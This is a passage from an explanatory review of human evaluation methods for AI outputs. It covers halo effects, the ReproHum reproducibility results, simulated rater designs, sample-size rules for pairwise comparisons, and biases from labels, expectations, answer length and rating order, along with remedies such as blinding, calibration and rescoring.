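The other five qualities (humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability) were more independent. Müller and colleagues interpret the pattern as a strong halo effect, in which raters form an overall impression of a chat and let it influence most of their answers. They recommend asking about only a few qualities, such as satisfaction and usefulness, because the other questions add little.

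A halo effect is plausible, but ratings can also rise and fall together because the qualities are related. Somebody who understands what kind of film you want will probably recommend a better one, and you will probably be more satisfied. The correlations between average ratings can't distinguish this from a halo effect, because the same people rated all 18 qualities.

One way to separate the two explanations is to take the understanding score from one rater and the ease-of-use score from another. If the scores are still closely related, the connection probably comes from the chats or from an impression that most readers share. If they are closely related only when the same person gives both, that person's overall impression is probably responsible. A single-rater evaluation can't include this check, which needs at least two raters per chat. When one person gives a tool high scores for both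 intent match and usability, the second score may therefore add little information to the first.

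## Repeating whole evaluations with new raters or resampled ratings

Repeating a whole evaluation with different people can show how much its results depend on the raters. In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries did this for published studies in which people had judged the output of language systems, such as summarisers and paraphrasing tools. Other researchers have simulated repetitions by drawing new samples from large sets of existing ratings, which is much cheaper and lets them compare ways of dividing the work among raters.

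### How many studies could be repeated

ReproHum's organisers had trouble finding studies to repeat. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 13% of the papers were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments the organisers selected turned out to have flaws that made them doubt whether a repetition would mean much. They had planned to repeat the experiments unchanged, but decided to standardise each one first and have two laboratories repeat it.

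*The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) describes one such problem, a "readability" question that asked for readability, grammar and clarity in a single mark. In another study, two laboratories recalculated the published scores from the original raters' answers, but their results matched neither the published scores nor each other. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a third paper that showed its results only as a bar chart, so the team repeating the evaluation had to estimate the scores by counting pixels. A second rater wouldn't have prevented any of these problems, but publishing the exact questions and every individual mark would have made them easier to find and fix.

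### How far the results moved

ReproHum's main measure of change is a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. With two runs, it's almost exactly the gap between the two scores as a percentage of their average, with scores measured from the bottom of the scale. For example, 4.71 and 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 5 are 3.71 and 2.85 points above the bottom. The gap of 0.86 is 26% of their average, 3.28. Belz and Thomson call anything up to about 10% good, 10% to 30% medium, and more than that poor.

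The 2025 report, probably the last in the series, lists 26 experiments repeated since 2023. By those standards, 8 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor.

How systems rank is often more important than their scores. The 2024 and 2025 reports cover 22 repetitions by ReproHum's partner laboratories. Eleven of these repetitions put every pair of systems in the same order as the original study. Across all 22, about 75% of the pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

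Scores can change a lot without affecting the ranking. Three groups of raters judged the readability of questions and answers about children's stories:

| Source of the questions and answers | Original study | Bucharest, 2024 | Twente, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| New AI system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Older AI system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |

All three groups agreed on the order, but the Twente raters were much stricter. Someone comparing the new system's original score of 4.71 with the Twente score of 4.38 for human writing would wrongly conclude that the system wrote better than people.

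Some rankings changed too, even with several raters. In one study, three raters ranked three explanations of each fact-check by how well they covered the important points, and the human-written explanations came first. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated the study with three PhD students and got the same overall order, but one student preferred one AI model's explanations to the human ones. If that student had been the only rater, the model would have ranked above the human writers. In another repetition at Peking University, three raters put the human explanations last.

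Results generally varied less in experiments with more raters. Of the 14 experiments with seven or more raters, 13 had a coefficient below 23%. In those with fewer raters, it ranged from 3% to 150%. The experiments also differed in their tasks and rating scales, so the number of raters may not be the only reason.

### Counting and checking facts

In the two experiments with the worst coefficients, people had to count something. In one, two researchers had counted repetitions in text from six versions of their own system. They found 79 in one version and none in another, while the people who repeated the count found 156 and 13. The average change was 150%, partly because a change from zero to any other count registers as about 200% on this measure. The ranking changed less, with 11 of the 15 pairs of versions staying in the same order.

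Repeating a fact-checking evaluation also gave different results. Two raters, who could search the internet, looked for errors in AI-written definitions of scientific terms. Both raters found an error in 16% of the first system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. When two new raters repeated the task, the shares were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system that had ranked best now ranked worst.

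These results are a reason for caution about objective proxies, because a count is only as reliable as the decisions about what to count. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a phrase is a repetition or whether a simplified definition is wrong. The duplicate count in Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold's benchmark should be more reliable, because deciding whether two links lead to the same paper takes much less judgment.

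### One repetition in detail

Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated a test of a program that highlights passages where a machine translation seems to have left something out or added something. In the original study, two linguists decided whether each highlighted passage was really mistranslated and chose a reason from a list. Each judged about 700 passages, including 466 that both judged.

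Plátek and colleagues hired two students who were native speakers of German and gave them the same English-to-German translations, instructions and software. The results for omissions changed dramatically:

| Share of highlighted passages that raters confirmed | Original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected omissions: real omission | 36.3% | 14.2% |
| Suspected omissions: any translation error | 39.4% | 22.1% |
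| Suspected additions: real addition | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Suspected additions: any translation error | 7.4% | 6.8% |

Most of the fall in real omissions came from one option on the list, for translations that left out something trivial or easy to infer. The original raters chose it 107 times and the new raters 7 times. The new raters were more likely to call such a translation correct and note that a minor detail was missing, an option they chose 103 times and the original raters 25 times. The gap was smaller for omissions of important information, which the new raters marked 80 times and the original raters 114 times. The two pairs of raters may therefore have noticed many of the same omissions but disagreed about whether minor ones were errors. An intent-match scale has a similar weakness if it doesn't specify whether an answer that leaves out something obvious can still get a 5.

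It would have been hard to predict this from the agreement within each pair. On whether a translation was correct, Cohen's kappa was 0.53 for the original pair and 0.60 for the new one. The original result's 95% confidence interval, about 33% to 40%, was also far above 14.2%. That interval allowed for chance in which passages the raters saw, but not for a change of raters. A single-rater evaluation can have the same problem if it reports a narrow margin of error based only on the number of prompts.

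The study's main conclusions held when it was repeated. The program was still better at detecting omissions than additions, though the gap shrank from 34.0 percentage points to 12.3. Plátek and colleagues also found a bug in the original analysis script, which had dropped just under 4% of the data. They couldn't install the rating software until the original researchers sent them a working copy.

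### How many raters studies use

The 26 ReproHum experiments give a rough idea of how many raters researchers use. The number is known for 22 of the original experiments. Fourteen had between two and seven raters, and the other eight had between 34 and 206. None had only one, but the organisers chose experiments with particular features, so they aren't a representative sample.

Published papers often don't report how well raters agreed, as Caban found for papers on AI agents. ReproHum's organisers sometimes couldn't calculate how well the old and new raters agreed on individual items because they didn't have all the original ratings. Belz, Thomson and colleagues write in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that researchers in the field hardly ever test whether human evaluations can be reproduced.

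Even researchers who study evaluation methods have paid little attention to reporting. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on problems with evaluating language systems. Only 24 dealt with how researchers report their results, while 102 dealt with the choice and quality of the measures.

### Simulating repeated studies

Actually repeating an evaluation is too expensive when there are many different designs to test. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues instead collected a large set of ratings and used it to simulate repetitions. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation and classified them by type and severity, and a formula turned these errors into a score.

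The translators rated translations of 181 documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three translators from a pool of seven rated each German translation, and three from a pool of six rated each Chinese one. This produced nearly 140,000 ratings of individual segments, most of which were one sentence long.

When two of these experienced raters ranked the systems using one document, the average Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese, so they put roughly a third of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. Over all the documents they had both rated, tau rose to 0.69 and 0.85. Replacing one professional with another would still have reversed about 16% of the pairs for German and 8% for Chinese. This is probably the most direct estimate, at least for translation, of how much one trained rater's ranking depends on who the rater is.

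To simulate a study, Riley and colleagues chose some of the documents and one of the three available ratings for each output. By changing the raters, they could create hundreds of versions of a study with the same design. They then calculated how often a second version supported the first.

The stable ranking probability is the share of comparisons between two versions of an evaluation in which every significant difference in the first version keeps its direction in the second. Suppose the first version finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C is significantly better than D. The second version supports the first if A again scores higher than B and C higher than D, even if the differences are no longer significant. The measure is strict because the whole comparison counts as a failure if either pair changes order.

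### Giving one rater every system's output

Giving the same rater all the systems' translations of a document produced the biggest improvement. It roughly doubled the stable ranking probability for German compared with assigning translations at random. This is a crossed design within each document, so a strict rater lowers every system's score instead of only a few systems' scores.

Riley and colleagues also tried giving each rater an equal number of outputs from every system, but from different documents. This helped a lot, though usually less than giving all translations of a document to the same rater. A rater may be strict only about certain subjects, for example, and this strictness affects all systems equally only if the rater scores their translations of the same text.

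Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings for German, but very unequal shares worked better for Chinese. Even the most unequal Chinese design needed two raters, because no translator had rated both halves of the documents, so the result doesn't show that one rater is enough. The Chinese raters also agreed unusually well about the systems' overall order, which made it matter less who did most of the work. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training.

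### Adjusting scores for strict raters

Researchers can also try to correct for strictness after collecting the scores. A common method is to convert each score to a z-score:

z-score = (score − rater's average) / standard deviation of the rater's scores

Suppose one rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1, 3 and 5. Their averages are 2 and 3, and their standard deviations are 1 and 2. Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1. The first rater's 3 becomes 1 because it is one standard deviation above that rater's average, while the second rater's 3 becomes 0 because it equals that rater's average.

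Riley and colleagues found that z-scores made rankings more stable, but they only weakly recommend using z-scores. The gain was modest when the study was already well designed, and larger when raters had very unequal workloads or when different raters rated different systems' translations of the same document.

Z-scoring assumes that the raters have seen outputs of similar quality. If each rater scores only one tool, every tool's average becomes zero, and any real difference between the tools disappears. If one person scores all the tools on the same prompts, every score changes by the same formula and the ranking of the averages stays the same, so z-scoring doesn't make the comparison more reliable.

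### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed budget for ratings, researchers can have one person rate each item or have several people rate fewer items. Riley and colleagues found that one rating per item consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings for half as many items, so they recommend using the budget to cover more items.

A simple formula shows why. If every rater scores all the tools on an equal share of the prompts, the error in a tool's average has three main parts:

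error variance = prompt variance / number of prompts + liking variance / number of raters + rating error variance / number of ratings

Prompt variance reflects how much better some prompts suit the tool than others. Liking variance reflects how much raters differ in their liking for this particular tool, and rating error covers their momentary slips. Rater severity is left out because it affects every tool equally in this design.

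In the earlier illustration, particular liking had a variance of 0.09 and residual error had a variance of 1.0. Suppose that half of the residual error comes from the prompts and half from slips. With 100 ratings for each tool, three designs give:

| Design | Prompts | Liking | Slips | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters, 20 prompts, five ratings each | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.21 |
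| Six raters, 100 prompts, one rating each | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| One rater, 100 prompts, one rating each | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.32 |

Each output is rated once in both the second and third designs, but the typical error is twice as large with a single rater. Riley and colleagues' advice applies to the second design, because their single-rated items came from pools of six and seven professionals. Their result does not support a study with one rater.

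### Why other simulations favour more raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated a perfect model, a slightly worse one and a large group of human raters, using patterns from real datasets of human ratings. With the total number of ratings fixed, several ways of comparing the models detected the difference more reliably with more raters per item and fewer items. With 1,000 items, the difference in average error was significant only with at least 25 raters per item.

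Pandita and colleagues included Homan and Korn, and used resampled ratings instead of invented ones. For each measure, they found the smallest budget that could detect the difference between two models, and then the number of ratings per item that gave the clearest result:

| Measure | Safety of chatbot conversations | Toxicity of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common label | 40 | 1 |
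| Average error against the raters' answers | 100 | 20 |
| Share of items on which one model is closer | 100 | 4 |

The studies conflict mainly because they have different goals. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average scores, and errors in individual ratings mostly cancel out in an average. Homan, Pandita and colleagues mostly wanted to know how closely a model's answers matched human opinion on each item, so they needed to know what people thought of that item.

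For example, suppose half of all people consider a comment toxic and a model correctly predicts 50%. If only one person rates the comment, the recorded opinion is either 0% or 100%, so the correct prediction appears to be off by 50 percentage points. Adding more comments doesn't help, because the same thing happens with every comment that divides opinion. With 100 raters per comment, the typical apparent error would be about 4 points.

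Homan and colleagues found that the best design depends on the measure, even within their simulations. When they counted how often one model was closer to human opinion than the other, more items were better than more raters per item. A small change in an item's average often doesn't change which model is closer, so extra ratings of the same item add less information.

Who the raters are and what they judge also matter. Riley and colleagues' translators did this kind of work regularly and followed detailed rules for classifying errors, and the team warns that its advice may not suit untrained raters. People's views on what is toxic or unsafe vary more, and training would not make everyone agree.

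But subjectivity can't fully explain the gap between the two columns in the table, because toxicity is subjective too. The toxicity dataset has only five ratings for each comment, so the simulated panel of 20 reused the same few people's answers. When Pandita and colleagues reduced the safety dataset from 123 raters to five, its results looked more like those for toxicity. They also tested no more than 100 ratings per item, so the true optimum for some measures could be higher. In some other simulations with the safety data, where the models were more alike and raters' habits were ignored, the best number of ratings per item fell to one for some measures. The figures of 40 and 100 are therefore not general targets.

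Riley and colleagues' goal is closer to that of someone comparing the average intent match of several AI tools. A sensible design for that comparison would divide many prompts among several raters and have each rater score every tool's answers to the prompts assigned to them. A few answers should still go to two or more raters so that their agreement can be measured. Finding out how opinions vary about one particular answer requires many people to rate that answer.

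### How many comparisons are enough

Instead of giving scores, raters can say which of two tools gave the better answer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, provides a rule for how many such judgments it takes to detect a real preference:

number of judgments ≈ 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

The win rate is the share of judgments in favour of one tool, leaving out ties. The rule uses the usual 5% significance level and gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

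The constant 2.63 is roughly (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25. A result must be 1.96 standard errors from an even split to be significant, and another 1.28 standard errors give a 90% chance of reaching significance. The variance of one judgment is about 0.25 when preferences are nearly even.

Lee's example is a win rate of 56%. The difference from an even split is 0.06, so the rule gives 2.63 / 0.0036, or about 731 judgments. Smaller differences need far more:

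| True win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

If a study with 100 judgments finds no significant preference, the tools may still differ enough to matter to users. Lee found that close contests are common on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgments, 17.6% had a win rate within ten points of an even split.

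Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and then applying the rule. The 56% in the example comes from a pilot of 50, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way. The true win rate could easily be 70%, which would need only 66 judgments, or 50%, which would mean there was no difference to detect. It's safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and calculate the number of judgments from that.

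The rule also assumes the best case, with no ties and independent judgments. If a fifth of the comparisons end in ties, 731 usable judgments take about 914 comparisons. The larger problem is that 731 judgments from one person aren't independent evidence of what people in general prefer. They would estimate that person's own win rate to within about 4 points. But if win rates typically differ by 10 points from one person to another, a lone rater's 56% is weak evidence of whether most users would prefer the same tool.

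## Experiments on what biases a rater and what reduces it

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that pushes them all in the same direction, such as a rater's fondness for a familiar brand. To measure such a bias, researchers keep the tool or text the same and change one thing about its presentation, such as its label. Any difference in the ratings beyond chance then comes from that change.

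### Brand names and labels

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 173 people a choice between two AI models. One was labelled with five stars for performance and a poor energy grade, the other with three stars and a good energy grade. Both were GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose the three-star model were less satisfied (a median of 5.33, against 6.00 for the others) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). The effect sizes were 0.26 and 0.27, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

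Because participants chose their own model, part of the gap may come from differences between the people who chose each one, rather than from the stars. For example, people who care most about energy use might be harder to please with any AI. Assigning the models at random would have ruled this out. The two models also shared an invented name, so the experiment doesn't show how much a brand like ChatGPT affects a score.

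Evidence about real brands is weaker. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and chose which pair to compare partly by familiarity and preference. They always knew which model they were judging, so the results can't separate the effect of the names from the quality of the answers. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that swapping the three brand names changed the scores, but the judges were language models.

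A label may affect people's first impressions of a model more than their later responses to it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had people argue with GPT-4o, which was labelled as coming from different countries. Participants had less social trust in the model labelled Chinese before the conversation, but the label didn't change how much the model persuaded them.

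Telling people that an AI wrote a text has a small and inconsistent effect on how they rate it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people each rated five pieces of relationship advice. GPT-4 had written half of the advice used in the experiment. On a five-point scale, the AI label lowered the average quality score by 0.22 points for GPT-4's texts and 0.12 points for human ones, but the effect wasn't significant by the team's strict standard. In a second experiment with 500 people, the label lowered quality scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

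In the first experiment, Festor and colleagues dropped 288 people who couldn't recall their instructions. This left groups of 155 to 268 people, which may no longer have been comparable. The rater also affected quality scores more than the label did. Differences between raters accounted for 29% of the variation in those scores, compared with 19% for differences between texts.

Other experiments found clearer effects. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label made an article seem less accurate to a representative sample of UK adults. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave comments lower overall ratings when the label credited an AI first and a person second than when it credited a person alone, and frequent use of AI didn't seem to reduce this effect. A general dislike of AI matters most when a study compares AI output with human work. If every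 output comes from an AI tool, that dislike should lower all the scores by a similar amount.

### Expecting an AI to help

Some researchers test for a placebo effect by telling participants that an AI is helping them when it isn't. In the second experiment of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), 75 people solved 40 word puzzles with no help and another 40 with a sham AI. The AI supposedly read their stress levels through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. Participants expected to solve about three more puzzles with it, but solved 61% either way. Afterwards, they still rated their performance higher with the sham AI (effect size 0.45).

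An earlier experiment with 255 people used the same webcam story but found no significant effect on ratings. Each of those people tried only one version, while the 75 people in the later experiment tried both. The experiments differed in other ways too, but comparing the versions directly may have strengthened the expectation. Someone who tries several AI tools in a row makes a similar comparison.

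Higher expectations don't always raise usability scores. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse under three descriptions:

| What participants believed | Expected performance (1–7) | Usability afterwards (0–100) | Speed and accuracy (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
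| Ordinary mouse | 3.6 | 83.2 | 5.54 |
| Mouse with predictive AI | 5.6 | 82.7 | 5.57 |
| Mouse with AI and a biosensor | 5.6 | 73.3 | 5.60 |

Neither usability nor performance differed significantly, though a study of 28 people could easily miss a small effect. The ten-point drop in the last row may have come from the real inconvenience of resting the left hand on a fake sensor. In interviews, however, people described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster. A reviewer's written comments could therefore show a placebo effect even when the questionnaire scores don't.

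Objective measures such as response time can also be biased, because expectations can change how people perform. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI even when the researchers told them to expect it to do badly. This suggests that warning raters not to expect much does little to reduce bias.

### Long and confident answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge from an AI's explanation how likely its answer was to be correct. In the experiments on length, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, worded with three degrees of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even though the extra text didn't make the answer more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones. More certain wording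 also raised their confidence. The models are old, but the finding is about how people judge explanations.

Length isn't always irrelevant, because a thorough answer often has to be longer. To separate the two, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards. The better document was usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, the team regenerated the worse document so that the difference in length was reversed. Their calculation assumes that length helps and hurts equally:

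- better document longer: advantage = quality + length
- better document shorter: advantage = quality − length

Subtracting the second line from the first gives twice the effect of length. Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the original advantage. This is more than half, which implies that the lawyers tended to prefer the worse document when it was longer.

### Order, fatigue and a stake in the result

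Experiments that isolate these three influences on ratings of generative AI seem to be scarce. Practice probably makes order matter for usability, as CUE-8 suggested. A study can measure the effect by having half the participants try tool A first and the other half tool B:

- A first: B's lead = difference in quality + order effect
- B first: B's lead = difference in quality − order effect

Suppose tool B leads tool A by 0.9 points when people try B second and by 0.3 when they try it first. The average lead, 0.6, estimates the difference in quality, and half the difference between the two leads, 0.3, is the advantage of coming second. This assumes that practice with A helps with B as much as practice with B helps with A.

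Fatigue and drift are hard to separate from learning. In Kuang and colleagues' three-week study, novelty, practice and boredom all changed at once. Researchers could isolate fatigue by giving raters the same outputs early in one session and late in another.

Developers who compare their own tool with a rival may favour their own when they choose prompts, decide what counts as a good answer and give scores. An experiment that paid some randomly chosen raters a bonus if a particular tool won would isolate the bias in scoring. Without such an experiment, it's hard to say how many points a stake in the result adds to a tool's score.

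### Hiding names and shuffling outputs

A lone rater can remove much of the effect of brands by hiding them. The rater saves every output as plain text, deletes anything that identifies the tool, and uses a spreadsheet to replace the names with random codes and shuffle the rows. The rater reveals the names only after all the scores are final. Hiding the brands would have removed the only difference between the two models in Klesel and Messer's experiment.

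Hiding the tools' names also makes it harder for someone with a stake in the result to favour a tool when scoring, but it doesn't stop that person from choosing prompts that suit it. Length and style still affect the scores, and a rater who collected the outputs may recognise some of them. To check for this, the rater can guess which tool produced each output before seeing the names. With five tools, random guessing would be right about 20% of the time, so a much higher figure means the rater could partly tell the tools apart.

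Shuffling the order of the tools prevents one tool from always coming last, when the rater is tired or has become stricter. The rater still gets tired, but the effect on the scores becomes random error instead of a bias against one tool.

Neither remedy works well for usability. A rater can't use ChatPDF without seeing that it is ChatPDF, and can't repeat their first experience of learning an interface. Balancing the order takes several people. Five tools, for example, could be rated by five people, with each tool coming first for one person, second for another, and so on. Before trying each tool, a lone rater can at least write down how good they expect it to be. Von Felten and colleagues recommend measuring expectations or including a placebo condition so that readers can judge whether expectations might explain the result.

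### Deciding what counts before scoring

Raters often change their standards as they see more outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 engineers and data scientists develop criteria for AI judges over 131 evaluations. Participants made their criteria more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own judgments. A rater who changes criteria halfway through a comparison judges the first and last tools by different standards.

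A rater can remove this error by writing down the intended user, their need and the minimum acceptable answer in advance. However, people find it hard to define good criteria before they know what the outputs look like. A practical compromise is to draft the criteria on a few practice outputs, finalize them, and then score new outputs. If the criteria still have to change, the rater should rescore everything. Fixed criteria don't help if the rater has misunderstood what users need.

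The design of the rating form can also affect how people rate. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues tested a form that hid definitions behind small icons, and many raters never found the definitions. The redesigned form labelled every point of the scale, made the definitions easier to open and kept the text in view. With it, raters chose the middle score 33 times, down from 59, and wrote more than three times as much about their reasons, but they took 16 minutes longer.

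That is encouraging, but each form had only five raters, and so many things changed that the labels may not have caused the improvement. Agreement rose only from 0.965 to 0.975. The confidence interval reported for both figures, −0.18 to 0.26, contains neither, so it must be a mistake. Describing each level should reduce confusion about what a 2 or a 4 means, but it can't stop a rater from being strict or preferring long answers.

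Another option is to replace one broad score with several questions that people can check. Kong and Cao (2026), in *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, do this for redundancy on websites. They ask what a page repeats, how many extra steps the repetition causes, and what still works if the main route fails. The second question becomes a subtraction:

extra steps = steps taken − fewest steps possible

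For intent match, a rater could ask whether an answer names all the studies that the paper names, whether it adds irrelevant ones, and whether it answers the question at all. Asking these questions separately makes disagreements easier to trace, but someone still has to choose the questions. Kong and Cao tested their method with two small AI models, not people. They withheld both models' scores because repeatable answers had still failed other checks. They also checked whether either model gave every page the same answer, since such a model would be perfectly consistent but useless.

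### Comparing outputs side by side

Many people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and simply choosing the better of two, with ties allowed.

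| | One at a time | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Shared errors marked consistently, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked consistently, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |

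Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha for whether raters judged the first translation better than, worse than or equal to the second. It was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Only one alpha rose much, from 0.23 to 0.36, and they don't consider the improvements significant.

The last two rows are more relevant to a lone rater, because they measure each translator's consistency with themselves. If two translations contained the same mistake, a translator who saw them separately often marked it in only one. Seeing them together largely fixed this. Some of the gain in consistency is almost automatic, because a translator can copy a mark from one translation to the other, even if the mark is wrong.

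Consistency also rose between translations that weren't shown together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards. But the translators did the one-at-a-time ratings in 2023 and the others in 2024, so an extra year of experience could also explain the change.

All three methods ordered the five Chinese pairs of systems identically. For German, choosing without marking errors reversed one pair, but that difference wasn't significant. Choosing without marking errors costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, so it is attractive when nobody needs to know what was wrong.

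Comparing two answers side by side removes some of the error that comes from using a scale inconsistently. It doesn't remove a preference for long answers, and it can't show whether the better answer is good enough. It also requires more judgments when there are many tools. Comparing every pair takes ten judgments per prompt for five tools and 45 for ten tools, while scoring takes one per tool.

### When a stricter rubric measures less

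Detailed rubrics (lists of criteria with points for each) can make raters agree by limiting what they look at. If a rubric leaves out something important, everyone who follows it will miss the same thing.

Yang and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared rubrics with side-by-side judgments. They recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge documents for 30 legal tasks, each written to an excellent, good or intermediate standard. Lawyers who chose between two documents preferred the one written to the higher standard 67% of the time. Rubric scores favoured that document only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring with a rubric also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes compared with 1.9 for side-by-side judgments. On about three-quarters of the criteria, two documents of different standards got the same points.

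The gap looks even larger when the lawyers' judgments are combined. The average correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. But the comparison figure combines about 17 judgments of each pair, so a lawyer working alone shouldn't expect to do nearly as well. Each task also had only three documents to rank, so swapping two neighbours in a correct ranking cuts the task's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

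If length accounts for 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance, only about 6 of the 17 percentage points come from something else. That is close to the rubrics' 4 points, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the qualities the team varied, such as nuance and willingness to take a position. The study is therefore better evidence that these rubrics missed something than that rubrics in general do. It also doesn't test whether making a rubric stricter raises agreement.

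Conversely, a rater who gives only an overall preference can miss a dangerous mistake that a specific question would catch. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the AI answers that won side-by-side comparisons on clinical cases were longer, and stronger preference went with worse scores on the safety-critical parts of a rubric. Fixed questions therefore make sense for anything an answer must get right, and comparisons for qualities that are hard to list in advance. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons.

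### Scoring a sample twice

A lone rater can measure their own consistency by scoring some outputs again. The old scores should be out of sight, the outputs in a new order, and the gap long enough for the rater to forget most of them. The typical error in one score is then:

standard deviation of one score's error = standard deviation of the changes / √2

Dividing by √2 is necessary because each change in score contains the error of two scores. Suppose someone scores 30 outputs twice and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The error in a single score is then about 0.57 points.

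The average change measures drift. In this example its margin of error is about 0.3 points, so a rater who has become 0.2 points stricter probably couldn't tell. If the scores did drift, shuffling the outputs keeps the comparison between tools fair, but scores from different weeks aren't directly comparable.

This check still misses lasting biases, and anyone who remembers the first scores will look more consistent than they are.

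### Adding a second person for part of the work

Two raters can reduce their disagreements by calibrating. They score a few practice examples separately, discuss where they differed, and write down a rule for each difference, such as whether an answer can get a 5 if it omits something obvious. Then they score new outputs without talking. Calibration mainly removes differences in how people interpret the scale. It doesn't remove a bias the raters share, and a persuasive rater may pass a bias on to the other during the discussion. The practice examples shouldn't count towards the agreement figure, because the raters have already resolved their differences on them.

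The second rater can score just a sample. If the first rater scores five tools on 20 prompts, or 100 outputs, the second could take four prompts at random and score all five tools' answers to each. Those 20 outputs add a fifth to the scoring work. This is better than picking 20 scattered outputs because the second rater's scores can also be compared across tools.

The raters can use these 20 outputs to estimate how much stricter one of them is, how often their scores are close, and how similarly they rank the outputs. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for these estimates in an illustrative case. In this case, the differences between the raters' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 80% of their scores are within a point of each other, and the scores correlate at 0.60.

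| Outputs scored by both | Gap in severity | Share within a point | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | ± 0.72 | 49% to 94% | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 of 100 | ± 0.47 | 58% to 92% | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 of 250 | ± 0.28 | 67% to 89% | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 of 500 | ± 0.20 | 71% to 87% | 0.46 to 0.71 |

The number of outputs that both raters score matters much more than the percentage of the total. Twenty are enough to reveal that one rater is a full point stricter, but not to distinguish poor agreement from good. If there are only 50 outputs, it would be better for the second rater to score all of them than a fifth.

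Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because each prompt has five outputs. If the raters interpret a prompt differently, they may disagree about all five.

The design is weakest at detecting a rater's preference for one tool. Both raters scored only four answers per tool, so the average gap between them on each tool has a standard error of 1/√4, or half a point. One rater could favor ChatPDF by half a point more than the other does without the data clearly showing it. The other 80 outputs still have only one score each. The second rater's work shows roughly how far to trust those scores but doesn't make them more accurate.

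## Studies that set ratings beside task success, time and logs

Instead of adding raters, an evaluator can use objective proxies, such as whether people finished a task or how long it took. Studies that collect both ratings and performance data mainly address validity, because they show whether one could stand in for the other.

### Satisfaction and performance in older usability tests

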